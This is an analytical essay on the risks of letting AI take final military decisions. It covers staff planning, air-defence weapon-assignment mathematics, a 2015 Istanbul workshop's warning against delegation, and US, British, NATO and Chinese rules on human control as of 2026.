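# Who Makes the Final Decision: The Risks of Delegating Military Decisions to AI

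## How a military decision is made and where a machine can enter it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence reports, draft plans, rank targets and, in some air-defence weapons, open fire. The argument about how far this should go is mainly about the final decision, which commits forces or fires a weapon and after which no one else has a say. Delegation means letting a machine take that decision, case by case or within limits people set in advance. *New Directions in Military and Security Studies* (Goztepe, Dizdaroğlu and Sağıroğlu) records a warning against delegation from a 2015 workshop at the Turkish War Colleges. To judge such a warning, a reader needs to know what military staffs and air-defence crews do and which parts of that work software can take over.

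How a military decision is made depends heavily on the time available. A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, may spend a day planning an attack, while a crew defending an airfield against an incoming missile may have a minute or two to respond.

### From mission to order

National armies plan in different ways, but Goztepe and colleagues point to a common core in which the staff (the officers who plan and coordinate on a commander's behalf) frames the problem, analyses the mission and works out options, and somebody decides. The US Army's version is the military decision-making process, a fixed sequence in which the staff analyses a mission, compares possible plans and obtains a decision. The Army's reference guide for staffs, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (December 2020), lists seven steps, which can be grouped into five. Staffs go back a step when they learn something new.

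Time is short throughout the process, and software appeals mainly because it could save some. As a rule, the headquarters keeps one third of the available time for its own planning and leaves two thirds to the units below it, which have to make plans too. If 36 hours are available, the headquarters has 12.

**Understanding the mission.** The staff reads the order from the headquarters above and extracts its stated and implied tasks, limits and deadlines. It also collects what it knows about the enemy, the ground and its own supplies. Language models suit this work. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, described for the Modern War Institute in 2026 how they fed their division's order into an AI tool during a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The tool listed tasks, constraints and deadlines, officers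 checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a usable first warning of the mission within an hour. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents on this same step.

**Developing courses of action.** A course of action is one of the alternative plans that a staff prepares for the commander to choose from. The staff tests whether each plan is feasible, legal and complete, whether it justifies the likely losses and resources, and whether it really differs from the others. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines one experimental system, COA-GPT, and notes that AI can generate several courses of action and reduce the staff's workload. The three captains deliberately kept their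 tools out of this step. Their plans officer built the options at the map with the commander, because this is when a headquarters decides where to mass its strength, what the reserve is for and how much risk to run. Their caution is reasonable, because a commander who picks one of three machine-written plans still takes the final decision, but only among options the software has produced.

To compare the plans, the staff first plays each one through, often as a war game in turns. In each turn, one side acts, the other reacts, and the first side adjusts. An intelligence officer plays the enemy. The Army guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn and 30 for each later turn, so a staff with three hours cannot play three plans through several turns each. The staff commonly uses a calculator to estimate losses from the combat power of the two sides, and the officer in charge corrects the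 result for things like morale. Full computer simulation is the most elaborate way to play a plan through. Staff college students have also used language models in their war games, according to Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026). The brigade at Fort Polk used an AI tool to write awkward questions about its own plan, such as what happens to the artillery schedule if the main attack breaks through half an hour early.

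The staff then scores the plans. One common method is to rank them on each criterion, with 1 as the best, and add up the ranks; the plan with the lowest total wins. Suppose plan A comes first on fuel and second on casualties, and plan B the reverse. Both total 3, whether the difference in casualties is one soldier or a hundred. The Army guide warns that the method can make "one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty". A computer will add the ranks faster and with fewer mistakes, but the total will be just as misleading, and someone will still have to decide how much a casualty counts against a gallon of fuel.

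**Deciding.** The staff recommends a plan, and the commander accepts it, changes it, or rejects all the options and tells the staff to start again. Once the commander has chosen a plan, the headquarters commits troops and supplies to it. Software can present the plans' scores and even recommend one. Here too, the captains let no AI tool set the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fires or sign an order.

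**Issuing orders.** The staff turns the chosen plan into a written order with maps, timings and tasks for each unit. At Fort Polk, the plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had produced a first draft in the correct format. The brigade completed three full orders, each in about 23 hours. These are the captains' own figures from a single exercise on a working, unclassified network, and they give no figure for a comparable staff without the tools. They report errors that included wrong unit names, invented control measures (the named lines and areas that coordinate movement) and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the captains write that any one of them could otherwise have led to friendly fire, so a machine that only does clerical work can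 still get soldiers killed.

### Support, delegation and the loop

The commander also makes decisions during the battle, and the staff lists the ones it expects in a table beforehand. Each row is written as a rule. In the Army guide's example, if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the 1st Battalion is down to 60 per cent of its combat power, the commander commits the reserve to the battalion's area. A programmer could easily turn that rule into code, but the guide lists committing the reserve among the decisions that only a commander can make.

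That row shows the difference between decision support and delegation. A decision support system gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the final decision to a person. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a 2025 article by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, sorts such tools by function into description, prediction and prescription. For the reserve, a descriptive tool would show on the map that the enemy has crossed the line, a predictive tool would estimate how long the battalion can hold, and a prescriptive tool would recommend sending the reserve now. All three leave the order to the commander. If the software sends the order itself when both conditions hold, the commander has delegated the decision, even though a human staff wrote the rule the day before.

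When a machine is able to act, a human in the loop must approve the action before it happens, while a human on the loop can stop the action but need not approve it. A human out of the loop can do neither. The difference matters when the person does nothing, because of distraction, doubt, a broken radio or too little time. If the human is in the loop, the weapon does not fire and an incoming missile may get through, whereas if the human is on the loop, the weapon fires. A human on the loop has therefore kept a veto but delegated the final decision in every case where nobody intervenes.

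Commanders tend to prefer the stricter arrangement. van Rijn and colleagues cite a study by their centre in which commanders wanted to make the final decision themselves, although the technology for fully autonomous systems, mainly tactical ones, already existed. But the labels describe who must approve an action, and that person may give it little thought. Decision support becomes hard to tell apart from automation when people follow its recommendations without further scrutiny. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that junior leaders in particular will probably do this as they come to trust the software, especially when they are in a hurry.

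### One engagement, from radar to missile

Air defence follows the same kind of sequence in far less time, and it is the area where software has the most developed role in the decision to fire. In *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) describe an operator who must judge the situation in real time, under severe stress, and assign the available weapons to protect particular places or units. Operators and computers usually share this work.

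The radar detects an object, and software joins the successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and heading but not its nationality.

The next step is identification, and the main electronic aid is identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery's equipment transmits a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code that an enemy should not be able to produce. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that gives no valid reply may be an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly jet with a faulty transponder or the wrong code loaded. The crew or its software then has to rely on other evidence, including flight plans, agreed safe corridors, and the object's speed and direction of approach. The result is a label, such as friendly,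 hostile or unknown.

Threat evaluation and weapon assignment software then ranks incoming objects by danger and allots weapons to them. The design in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* rates the threat each aircraft poses to the protected assets, and the wider system uses those ratings to propose engagements of "observed enemy aircraft". Calling an aircraft "enemy" means that somebody or something has already determined whose it is.

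The software also needs figures for how well each weapon works against each kind of target. In *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), these figures come from stored libraries of threats and weapons, with entries such as fighters, helicopters and transport aircraft. The software therefore combines live radar data with numbers that someone entered long before the engagement.

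Last, the battery fires. Lötter and van Vuuren (2016), in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, treat the software as an aid to a fire control officer, which puts a human in the loop. With little technical change, the same output could launch the missile unless the officer objects.

### The weapon-assignment problem

Allotting weapons to targets is a standard problem in operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well. The software chooses the numbers $x_{ij}$ so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

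$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The index $j$ runs over the threats and $i$ over the types of weapon. $V_j$ is the value of threat $j$, which here means the damage the defender expects if it gets through. $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability, the chance that one weapon of type $i$ destroys threat $j$. $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ to fire at threat $j$, and it is the only variable the software sets.

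In the formula, one shot of type $i$ misses threat $j$ with probability $1-p_{ij}$. Raising that to the power $x_{ij}$ gives the chance that all the shots of that type miss, and multiplying across the types gives the chance that the threat survives every shot. Multiplying this by $V_j$ gives the expected loss from that threat, and the formula adds up these losses over all threats. Each $x_{ij}$ must be a whole number, and the battery cannot fire more weapons of a type than it has.

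Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives this minimisation with the two letters swapped and states that the multiplication assumes the shots are independent. This is a strong assumption, because if jamming or a bad radar track makes one interceptor miss, it will probably make the next one miss too. The true chance of survival is then higher than the formula gives.

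Suppose the battery has two identical interceptors and detects two tracks, with values 10 and 6. Each shot has a kill probability of 0.7 against either track, so one shot misses with probability 0.3 and two shots at the same track both miss with probability 0.09.

| Allocation | Expected loss, first track | Expected loss, second track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor on each | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
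| Both on the first | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Both on the second | 10.0 | 0.54 | 10.54 |

Firing one shot at each track is best. Firing both at the first would make sense only if the second were worth less than 3.

If the second track is a friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile, the calculation is still correct for the labels given. The best answer is still one interceptor on each track, with an expected loss of 4.8, so the battery fires at its own side with a 70 per cent chance of a kill. With the right label, the battery would fire both interceptors at the first track, and the expected loss would be 0.9. The wrong label therefore endangers a friendly crew and also raises the expected loss from the real attacker to 3.

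Better software for solving the formula would not help, because the solution was already the best one available. A better interceptor makes the outcome worse, since at a kill probability of 0.9 the friendly pilot has a one in ten chance of surviving. An officer in the loop may not catch the mistake either, because the officer sees a sensible allocation against two tracks labeled hostile. To stop the shot, the officer has to doubt the label, and needs information from a source other than the one that produced it.

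Norkin discusses versions of the formula that include the cost of ammunition or cap the chance that a dangerous target survives, but neither accounts for the possibility that a target is friendly. An engineer could add this by defining $h$ as the probability that the second track is hostile and $F$ as the loss from shooting down a friend. Leaving aside other uses for the missile, a shot lowers the expected loss only if $6h$ is greater than $(1-h)F$. If the defender sets $F$ at 54, nine times the value of the threat, the track must be more than 90 per cent likely to be hostile before the software recommends firing. But someone has to choose $F$, which no sensor can measure, and $h$ has to come from the same identification step that produced the wrong label.

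## What the 2015 Istanbul workshop advised commanders, and why

On 10 and 11 March 2015, the Turkish War Colleges Command in Istanbul hosted the International Conference on Military and Security Studies (ICMSS-2015). Officers, academics and defence industry staff attended from 18 countries. One of the four workshops covered decision making and artificial intelligence, and Goztepe and colleagues published the workshop's results that June. They urged armies to use AI as widely as possible, but warned commanders that leaving the final decision to a machine could kill their own troops.

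The article by Goztepe and colleagues summarises a workshop and is not Turkish military doctrine. The journal's record lists no citations of it, so the official rules that now resemble its advice probably did not come from it. It is useful because it collects, in a few pages, most of the reasons people still give for keeping a human in charge.

### Who took part and what they meant by AI

The workshop's 27 participants were 12 war college students, four academics, two researchers, two other military staff, and seven visitors from the United States, Azerbaijan, Italy and Mali. Eleven participants returned feedback forms.

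The organisers wanted a framework for military decision making. According to Goztepe's (2015) editorial, *International Conference on Military and Security Studies (ICMSS-2015)*, they asked how to validate scientific decision methods for military use, at which level of command those methods are valid, and how armies could adopt AI applications. Participants heard short presentations and then discussed how the methods would apply to a case study.

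The discussion produced 23 recommendations and remarks, lettered a to w. Goztepe and colleagues do not say who proposed each one or how many participants agreed with it. The list therefore shows only what a small group, nearly half of them students, found sensible in 2015.

The participants also used "AI" for methods that few people would now call AI. Three of the 11 papers used or proposed multi-criteria methods, which score options against several weighted criteria. These methods are a more careful version of the rank-adding that army staffs do by hand. Two of the three papers used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. Another paper used game theory to compare how well force and persuasion work against an insurgency, and another described Turkish software for weapon assignment. Only one abstract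 describes a system that learns from examples, a neural network that estimated which Turkish soldiers were at risk of suicide. The other five papers covered subjects such as crisis leadership, pilots' judgement and weapons procurement.

Even specialists at the time would have classed much of this as operations research. Kahraman, Cevik Onar and Oztaysi (2015) describe multi-criteria decision making that way, and Kahraman co-wrote one of the workshop papers.

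The workshop's warning about data mainly concerned simpler, multi-criteria tools, and it covers only part of what can go wrong with newer systems such as large neural networks. When a multi-criteria tool recommends a bad plan, an officer can in principle open the calculation and find the wrong figure or weight. A large neural network has no such list of weights to inspect, and it can give a wrong answer even when its input is correct.

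### Adopt the tools, keep the decision

Goztepe and colleagues, who wrote the warning, were enthusiastic about military AI. They conclude that whether to use it in the military decision-making process is no longer in question, and that future armies will need it to survive. They want decision support at every level of command, a separate unit to look after it, better planning software for NATO and simulators that help pilots practise fast decisions. One of their reasons, which they illustrate with a Turkish saying that a smart man is not bitten twice from the same hole, is that software can serve as an institution's memory and stop it repeating mistakes.

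The workshop warned commanders that using AI alone, or leaving the final decision to it, may cost the lives of friendly forces. Trusting AI alone may also be dangerous because bad or missing data can lead the system to a wrong conclusion. The workshop therefore advised armies to treat AI "mostly" as a supporting tool. It was firmer about air-defence software, saying that "leaders or commanders always say the last word".

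These statements differ in strength. A commander who is aware of a risk may still accept it, and the word "mostly" leaves room for exceptions. Only the remark about the leader having the last word allows no exceptions, and it concerns the software for which this is hardest to arrange. According to the abstract of the weapon-assignment paper, an experienced operator can assign weapons by hand when there are a few radar tracks, but not when there are tens of tracks and defended sites, as there usually are. The leader can then do little more than approve or stop what the software proposes.

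Two further reasons concern what the systems can do. The participants observed that military problems are about whether to kill, and that AI may not be mature enough for that. This objection weakens as the systems improve, so a judgement from 2015 cannot settle it today. The second reason, which may hold for longer, is that one decision often creates the next problem or requires a further decision, so a tool may not take every aspect into account. For example, software that recommends sending the reserve to close a gap may be right about the gap but leave the commander with nothing to send when the enemy attacks elsewhere an hour later.

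The participants also asked how much risk is acceptable under different conditions, and whether that is a matter of calculation or emotion. They left both questions unanswered but called for clear instructions on which AI method an army will use to reach a decision, and how and when it will use it. This may be their most practical request, since it would settle the matter before a crew has two minutes to act. But such instructions could also permit delegation. An order letting a battery fire automatically only at ballistic missiles, for example, would be clear about how and when to use the software.

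The remaining two reasons have little to do with data quality. An army that depends too much on technology gives the enemy a weakness to exploit, so Goztepe and colleagues recommend national hardware and software and stronger cyber defence. A commander's final say helps here only if the commander and staff can still work when the system is down or an intruder has altered its output.

Goztepe and colleagues also warn that bias in framing a problem can steer the programmers, and therefore the software, towards a result nobody wants. Suppose a staff asks for the fastest route to a bridge when the unit needs to arrive with enough troops to hold it. The software may answer the question correctly and still recommend a road where the unit will take heavy losses. For this reason, they want experienced leaders to guide the process, which is sensible, but less so if the same leader framed the problem.

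### The argument in four premises

Goztepe and colleagues never set out their case as a single argument. The following is a reconstruction that joins remarks from different parts of their report, and the wording is not theirs:

1. When its data are bad or missing, a machine recommends the wrong action.
2. The machine does not notice that anything is wrong.
3. An experienced commander does notice.
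4. A commander's final decision therefore costs fewer friendly lives than a machine's.

If all four claims are true, commanders who care about their troops should keep the final decision. Goztepe and colleagues cite no battle, exercise or accident to support any of them, and the workshop ran no experiment. They say the literature has too few military cases to provide a good example.

They give the most support to the claim that bad data lead to bad recommendations. They explain that turning raw data into a clean set an algorithm can use is demanding, so errors are likely to get through. A friendly aircraft labelled hostile, for example, misleads weapon-assignment software. They do not estimate how often this happens or how serious the results are.

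The claim that the machine fails to detect false data has less support. The closest argument for it is the remark that a tool may overlook some aspects of a problem, but that concerns what the designers left out, and a tool with a complete model could still receive false data. The claim is also too broad. A programmer can make software reject an empty field, an impossible speed or a three-week-old report. The dangerous errors are the ones that look normal, such as a friendly unit's position that was correct yesterday, and these may look just as normal to an officer.

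They assert, but do not show, that an experienced commander will notice. They support the claim by appealing to the value of intuition.

### Intuition as the safeguard

Goztepe and colleagues write that people will need intuition to close the gap between the computer and the human, however far automated systems develop. They argue that even the most advanced systems use rational algorithms and cannot make intuitive decisions. Yet earlier in the same report, they concede that experience is becoming less relevant and intuition less dependable, because operating conditions are unfamiliar and keep changing. They do not reconcile the two statements. The concession weakens their argument because a database is also most likely to be out of date in unfamiliar conditions, so the commander's judgement may become less reliable just when the software needs correcting.

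The recognition-primed decision model, which the workshop's papers drew on, provides a better case for intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it from interviews with fire commanders about recent, difficult incidents. As Klein (2008) describes it, the commander first recognises a familiar type of situation, which brings to mind which signs matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action in this building, orders it if it would work, adapts it if it would almost work, and otherwise moves on to the next most typical action. In these studies, commanders made some 80 to 90 per cent of their decisions this way, without comparing a list of options.

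In the model, a person who recognises a situation forms expectations about it, and stops to reassess when events contradict them. A commander might catch a machine's mistake this way. If the software reports an enemy battalion in a village, an officer who has seen battalions in villages will expect vehicle tracks, radio traffic and frightened residents. If patrols find none of these, the officer has a reason to doubt the report.

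Whether such doubts are reliable depends on how the officer learned. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how often expert judgement fails, set out with Klein to map their disagreement, and they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not, and they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to whether it is sound, because mistaken hunches feel the same.

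Kahneman and Klein also expect people to be expert in some parts of their job and not in others. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found expertise among test pilots and photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. By the same reasoning, a brigade commander may have excellent intuition about how tired a battalion is or how long it needs to cross a river, because he or she has judged these things many times in exercises and soon seen the results.

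Spotting a bad recommendation from software is a different skill. To learn it, a commander would have to see many recommendations, some of them wrong, and soon find out which were wrong. War seldom allows this, partly because a rejected plan isn't carried out, so the commander can't see whether it would have worked. Training could offer more of this practice. The simulators that the workshop wanted for pilots might work if instructors planted errors in the data and afterwards showed trainees what they had missed.

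The claim that machines cannot have intuition is weaker still. Kahneman and Klein accept the economist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" of patterns stored in memory. On that definition, a machine could in principle do something similar, and the neural network in the workshop's own suicide study learned its patterns from examples. The commander's firmer advantage is information that never reached the database, such as a conversation that morning with the officer whose unit is supposed to be on the hill. Such information can save lives, but commanders don't always have it, and an air-defence crew at night may know only what is on the screen.

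Officers and scholars still disagree about how much command depends on human intuition. Ogigau (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the terms of the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe command as choice under incomplete information, time pressure, enemy deception and mortal danger. Gallitelli also draws on Clausewitz to warn planners against relying too much on algorithms and numerical measures. In War Room's *Beyond Intuition* (2024), a US Army War College podcast, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras argue instead that human intuition is not indispensable, even though people might wish it were. War Room describes a century of argument in the US Army between those who wanted to sharpen commanders' intuition and those who wanted a more scientific staff process.

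The conditions Clausewitz described support the case for intuition less than they may seem to. Missing information and enemy deception mislead software, but they also make the environment less regular, and by Kahneman and Klein's test, reliable intuition is hard to acquire in an irregular environment.

### From catching errors to saving lives

Even if commanders do notice some of the machine's errors, it does not follow that fewer of their troops die. Commanders can also overrule a recommendation that was right. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the share of those wrong ones that the commander corrects, and $f$ the share of sound recommendations that the commander replaces with a wrong decision. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

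$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The first part counts the machine's errors that the commander lets through, and the second counts the errors the commander adds. The total is lower than $e$, the machine's own error rate, only if $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)f$.

Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the commander corrects half of them, removing 5 errors. If the commander also spoils one in ten of the 90 sound recommendations, that adds 9 errors, and the total rises from 10 to 14. If the commander spoils only one in 30, that adds 3, and the total falls to 8. As the software improves, the commander can spoil fewer sound recommendations before the errors added cancel the errors removed. With only 2 wrong recommendations in 100, correcting half of them removes one error, and spoiling a single sound recommendation cancels the gain.

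These numbers are invented, and every error is counted as equally serious, though errors rarely are. A defender of the workshop's advice could reply that commanders mostly overrule the machine when the stakes are high and the evidence looks odd, so their corrections prevent more harm than their mistakes cause. That may be so, but Goztepe and colleagues give no figures to judge this by.

They also leave out the time that checking takes. One reason they give for bringing in AI is that even the shortest delay in the planning process may be fatal in an extremely urgent situation. But a commander who stops to check the machine's recommendation also causes a delay. A brigade usually has time to check, but for an air-defence battery, checking could lead to friendly deaths.

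Another Turkish officer later drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same pressure. Major Mehmet Bayram of the Turkish Air Force, writing for a NATO centre on air power, expects humans to become "subsidiaries" as battles grow more complex and demand faster decisions. Bayram (2021) argues in *Bots Taking Over* that machines will decide in milliseconds and be more accurate most of the time. He still regards the consequences of a wrong decision as the vital issue, and he offers no more data on friendly losses than the workshop did.

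## What current rules require of the human who decides

The Istanbul workshop could only give advice, but armed forces now have written rules on the same question. In 2026, senior US officials say that in practice AI helps and people decide, much as the workshop's participants would have wanted. The rules are less strict than this practice. They require weapons that people can control and commanders who answer for the results, but they leave room for a machine to make the final decision in a particular attack.

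### What Directive 3000.09 demands of a weapon

The most detailed of these rules is US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which differ in whether an operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself towards a particular formation of enemy tanks picked by an officer is therefore semi-autonomous. A missile that hunts for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group. An air-defence battery that fires unless the crew stops it also counts as autonomous, even though it has a human on the loop.

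The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requires designers to make human judgment possible, and a commander can exercise that judgment before any target appears. For example, the commander of an airfield might weigh the threat, check which friendly aircraft will be flying, and then order a battery to fire automatically at ballistic missiles coming from the north for the next two hours. If a missile arrives an hour later, the battery fires without further human approval, which the directive does not require.

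How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, pointed out that the 2023 text again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a US defence think tank, noted that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it had long been central to the US position in UN talks. The vagueness is useful in practice, since a crew facing twenty missiles can't consider each one as carefully as a planner can consider whether to strike a building. But it also means there is no clear minimum that a commander has to meet.

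The Department of Defense sets more exact requirements for the weapon itself. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get operator input before continuing. Operators must be able to see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources.

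These demands are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. Friendly fire fits that definition. The directive's goal is to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not to remove it by never firing. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so someone still has to decide how many friendly losses to accept in exchange for a working air defence.

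US rules require three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or mass attacks, provided they select equipment rather than people as targets. Workshop participants were firmest that the leader should have the final say in air defence, but this is where the US rules make delegation easiest. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to notify Congress of any such waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

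The directive applies only to weapons, which on the most natural reading leaves out planning software and most other decision support. It probably also leaves out much of what the Maven Smart System does. US forces use this Palantir-built software to combine intelligence and prepare targets. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Pentagon's chief AI officer showed in a company video how Maven identifies potential targets and moves them into a queue of work for military leaders to consider. Under this directive, software that proposes a thousand targets to people may need no senior approval, even though a drone that picks one target by itself may need two rounds of it. The usual defence is that people still decide on each of the thousand targets, which is reassuring only if they have the means to decide well.

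### What officials have said and ordered in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy memo is mainly about speed and scale. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes its aim of making the military "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". This is consistent with the workshop, which also wanted AI at every level of command.

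Later in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas. This describes current practice, which he can change without asking the Senate. A Pentagon official went further, telling CNN that under the 2023 directive a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not support this claim, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human input.

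The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces choose what to attack, also covers future AI systems. The department approved a new version in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine describes today's systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. It also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop and so delegate more to AI. It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, mentions a warning against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. The Pentagon replied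 to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply can be consistent with the doctrine's new chapter, since the reply concerns the present and the chapter concerns the future.

President Trump then ordered a revision of the directive itself. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and required him to review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. There appears to be no public report on whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to the rules as of December 2026.

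The memorandum requires the updated text to ensure that forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House also wants AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum holds commanders accountable, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, surveillance and privacy, and no part of the memorandum requires a person to approve an attack.

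Some members of Congress want more precise answers. In a letter published by his office, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the updated directive will prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from causing friendly-fire incidents against US troops. This was also a concern at the workshop, and Hegseth could act on it.

Congress had not settled the rules for autonomous weapons and military AI by October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the final defence bill as still pending. A Senate committee had approved draft rules, but they faced an uncertain path through the full Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version, approved on the day Trump signed his memorandum, would require the Pentagon to update its directive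 but leave it more freedom over the content. Although Congress had not decided which rules should apply, Hegseth had already ordered preparations for a separate command for autonomous warfare. He wants a path to that command by October 2027.

For software outside the directive, the Pentagon relies mostly on less binding guidance. A 2021 memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring, but it is "not a department instruction", according to the official who led a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most had taken at least first steps, and some projects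 were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, but weak compliance would not be surprising, because the Pentagon office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. US forces used its language model Claude to sift data for potential targets in the 2026 war with Iran, but Anthropic wanted to rule out Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. It argues that current models are too unreliable to fire weapons without a person.

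The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command decide how forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. The White House also argues on military grounds that no company should be able to disable or alter a system that troops depend on in battle. Crowell & Moring read the June memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

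The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. A US appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026).

Anthropic's limit on weapons would have been stricter than the directive, because it excluded a kind of delegation that the directive allows. But the Pentagon could easily have avoided the limit by buying a model from another company, so a contract is a poor place for a rule meant to apply to a whole army.

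### Britain, NATO, China and the UN talks

America's allies use similar words but apply them to more kinds of software. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the main texts. The November 2024 version of Britain's rulebook for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), calls for "appropriate human oversight". The wider British policy uses the stronger-sounding phrase "meaningful human control" but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. As in the US directive, what these texts require depends largely on what counts as "appropriate".

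The British and NATO texts cover AI in defence generally, so they apply to programs that rank targets or draft plans as well as to weapons. British policy requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and NATO's principles call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. These are principles for each government to put into practice, and they do not specify how long an officer must look at a target before approving it.

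Not all officers who work with these principles think they rule out automatic fire. In *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, an article hosted by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, the Dutch officer Scherrenburg writes that prevailing doctrine keeps humans in the loop for "most activities". He describes a missile-defence system that can activate itself and respond within set limits when all its subsystems show a green signal. He sees the benefit in speed but worries about situations outside those limits. This is his own view, not NATO policy.

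China has defined what states should ban much more narrowly. In a working paper for the UN talks in 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they work without human control throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The wording suggests that a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, so a switch that lets the crew stop it would be enough to exclude it. The paper is about weapons, so it does not deal with decision support.

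| Text | Who must decide | What that person must know | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | People must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment, but a weapon may select and attack targets itself | How the weapon works, its limits and its current status | Only if it is part of a weapon |
| British JSP 936 and related policy | People exercise oversight and control suited to the context | How the system works and what its outputs mean, as far as appropriate | Yes |
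| NATO principles | People carry clear responsibility, with no rule on who approves an attack | Enough to understand the system, as far as appropriate | Yes |
| China's 2022 working paper | People must keep some control and be able to stop the weapon | No specific standard | No |

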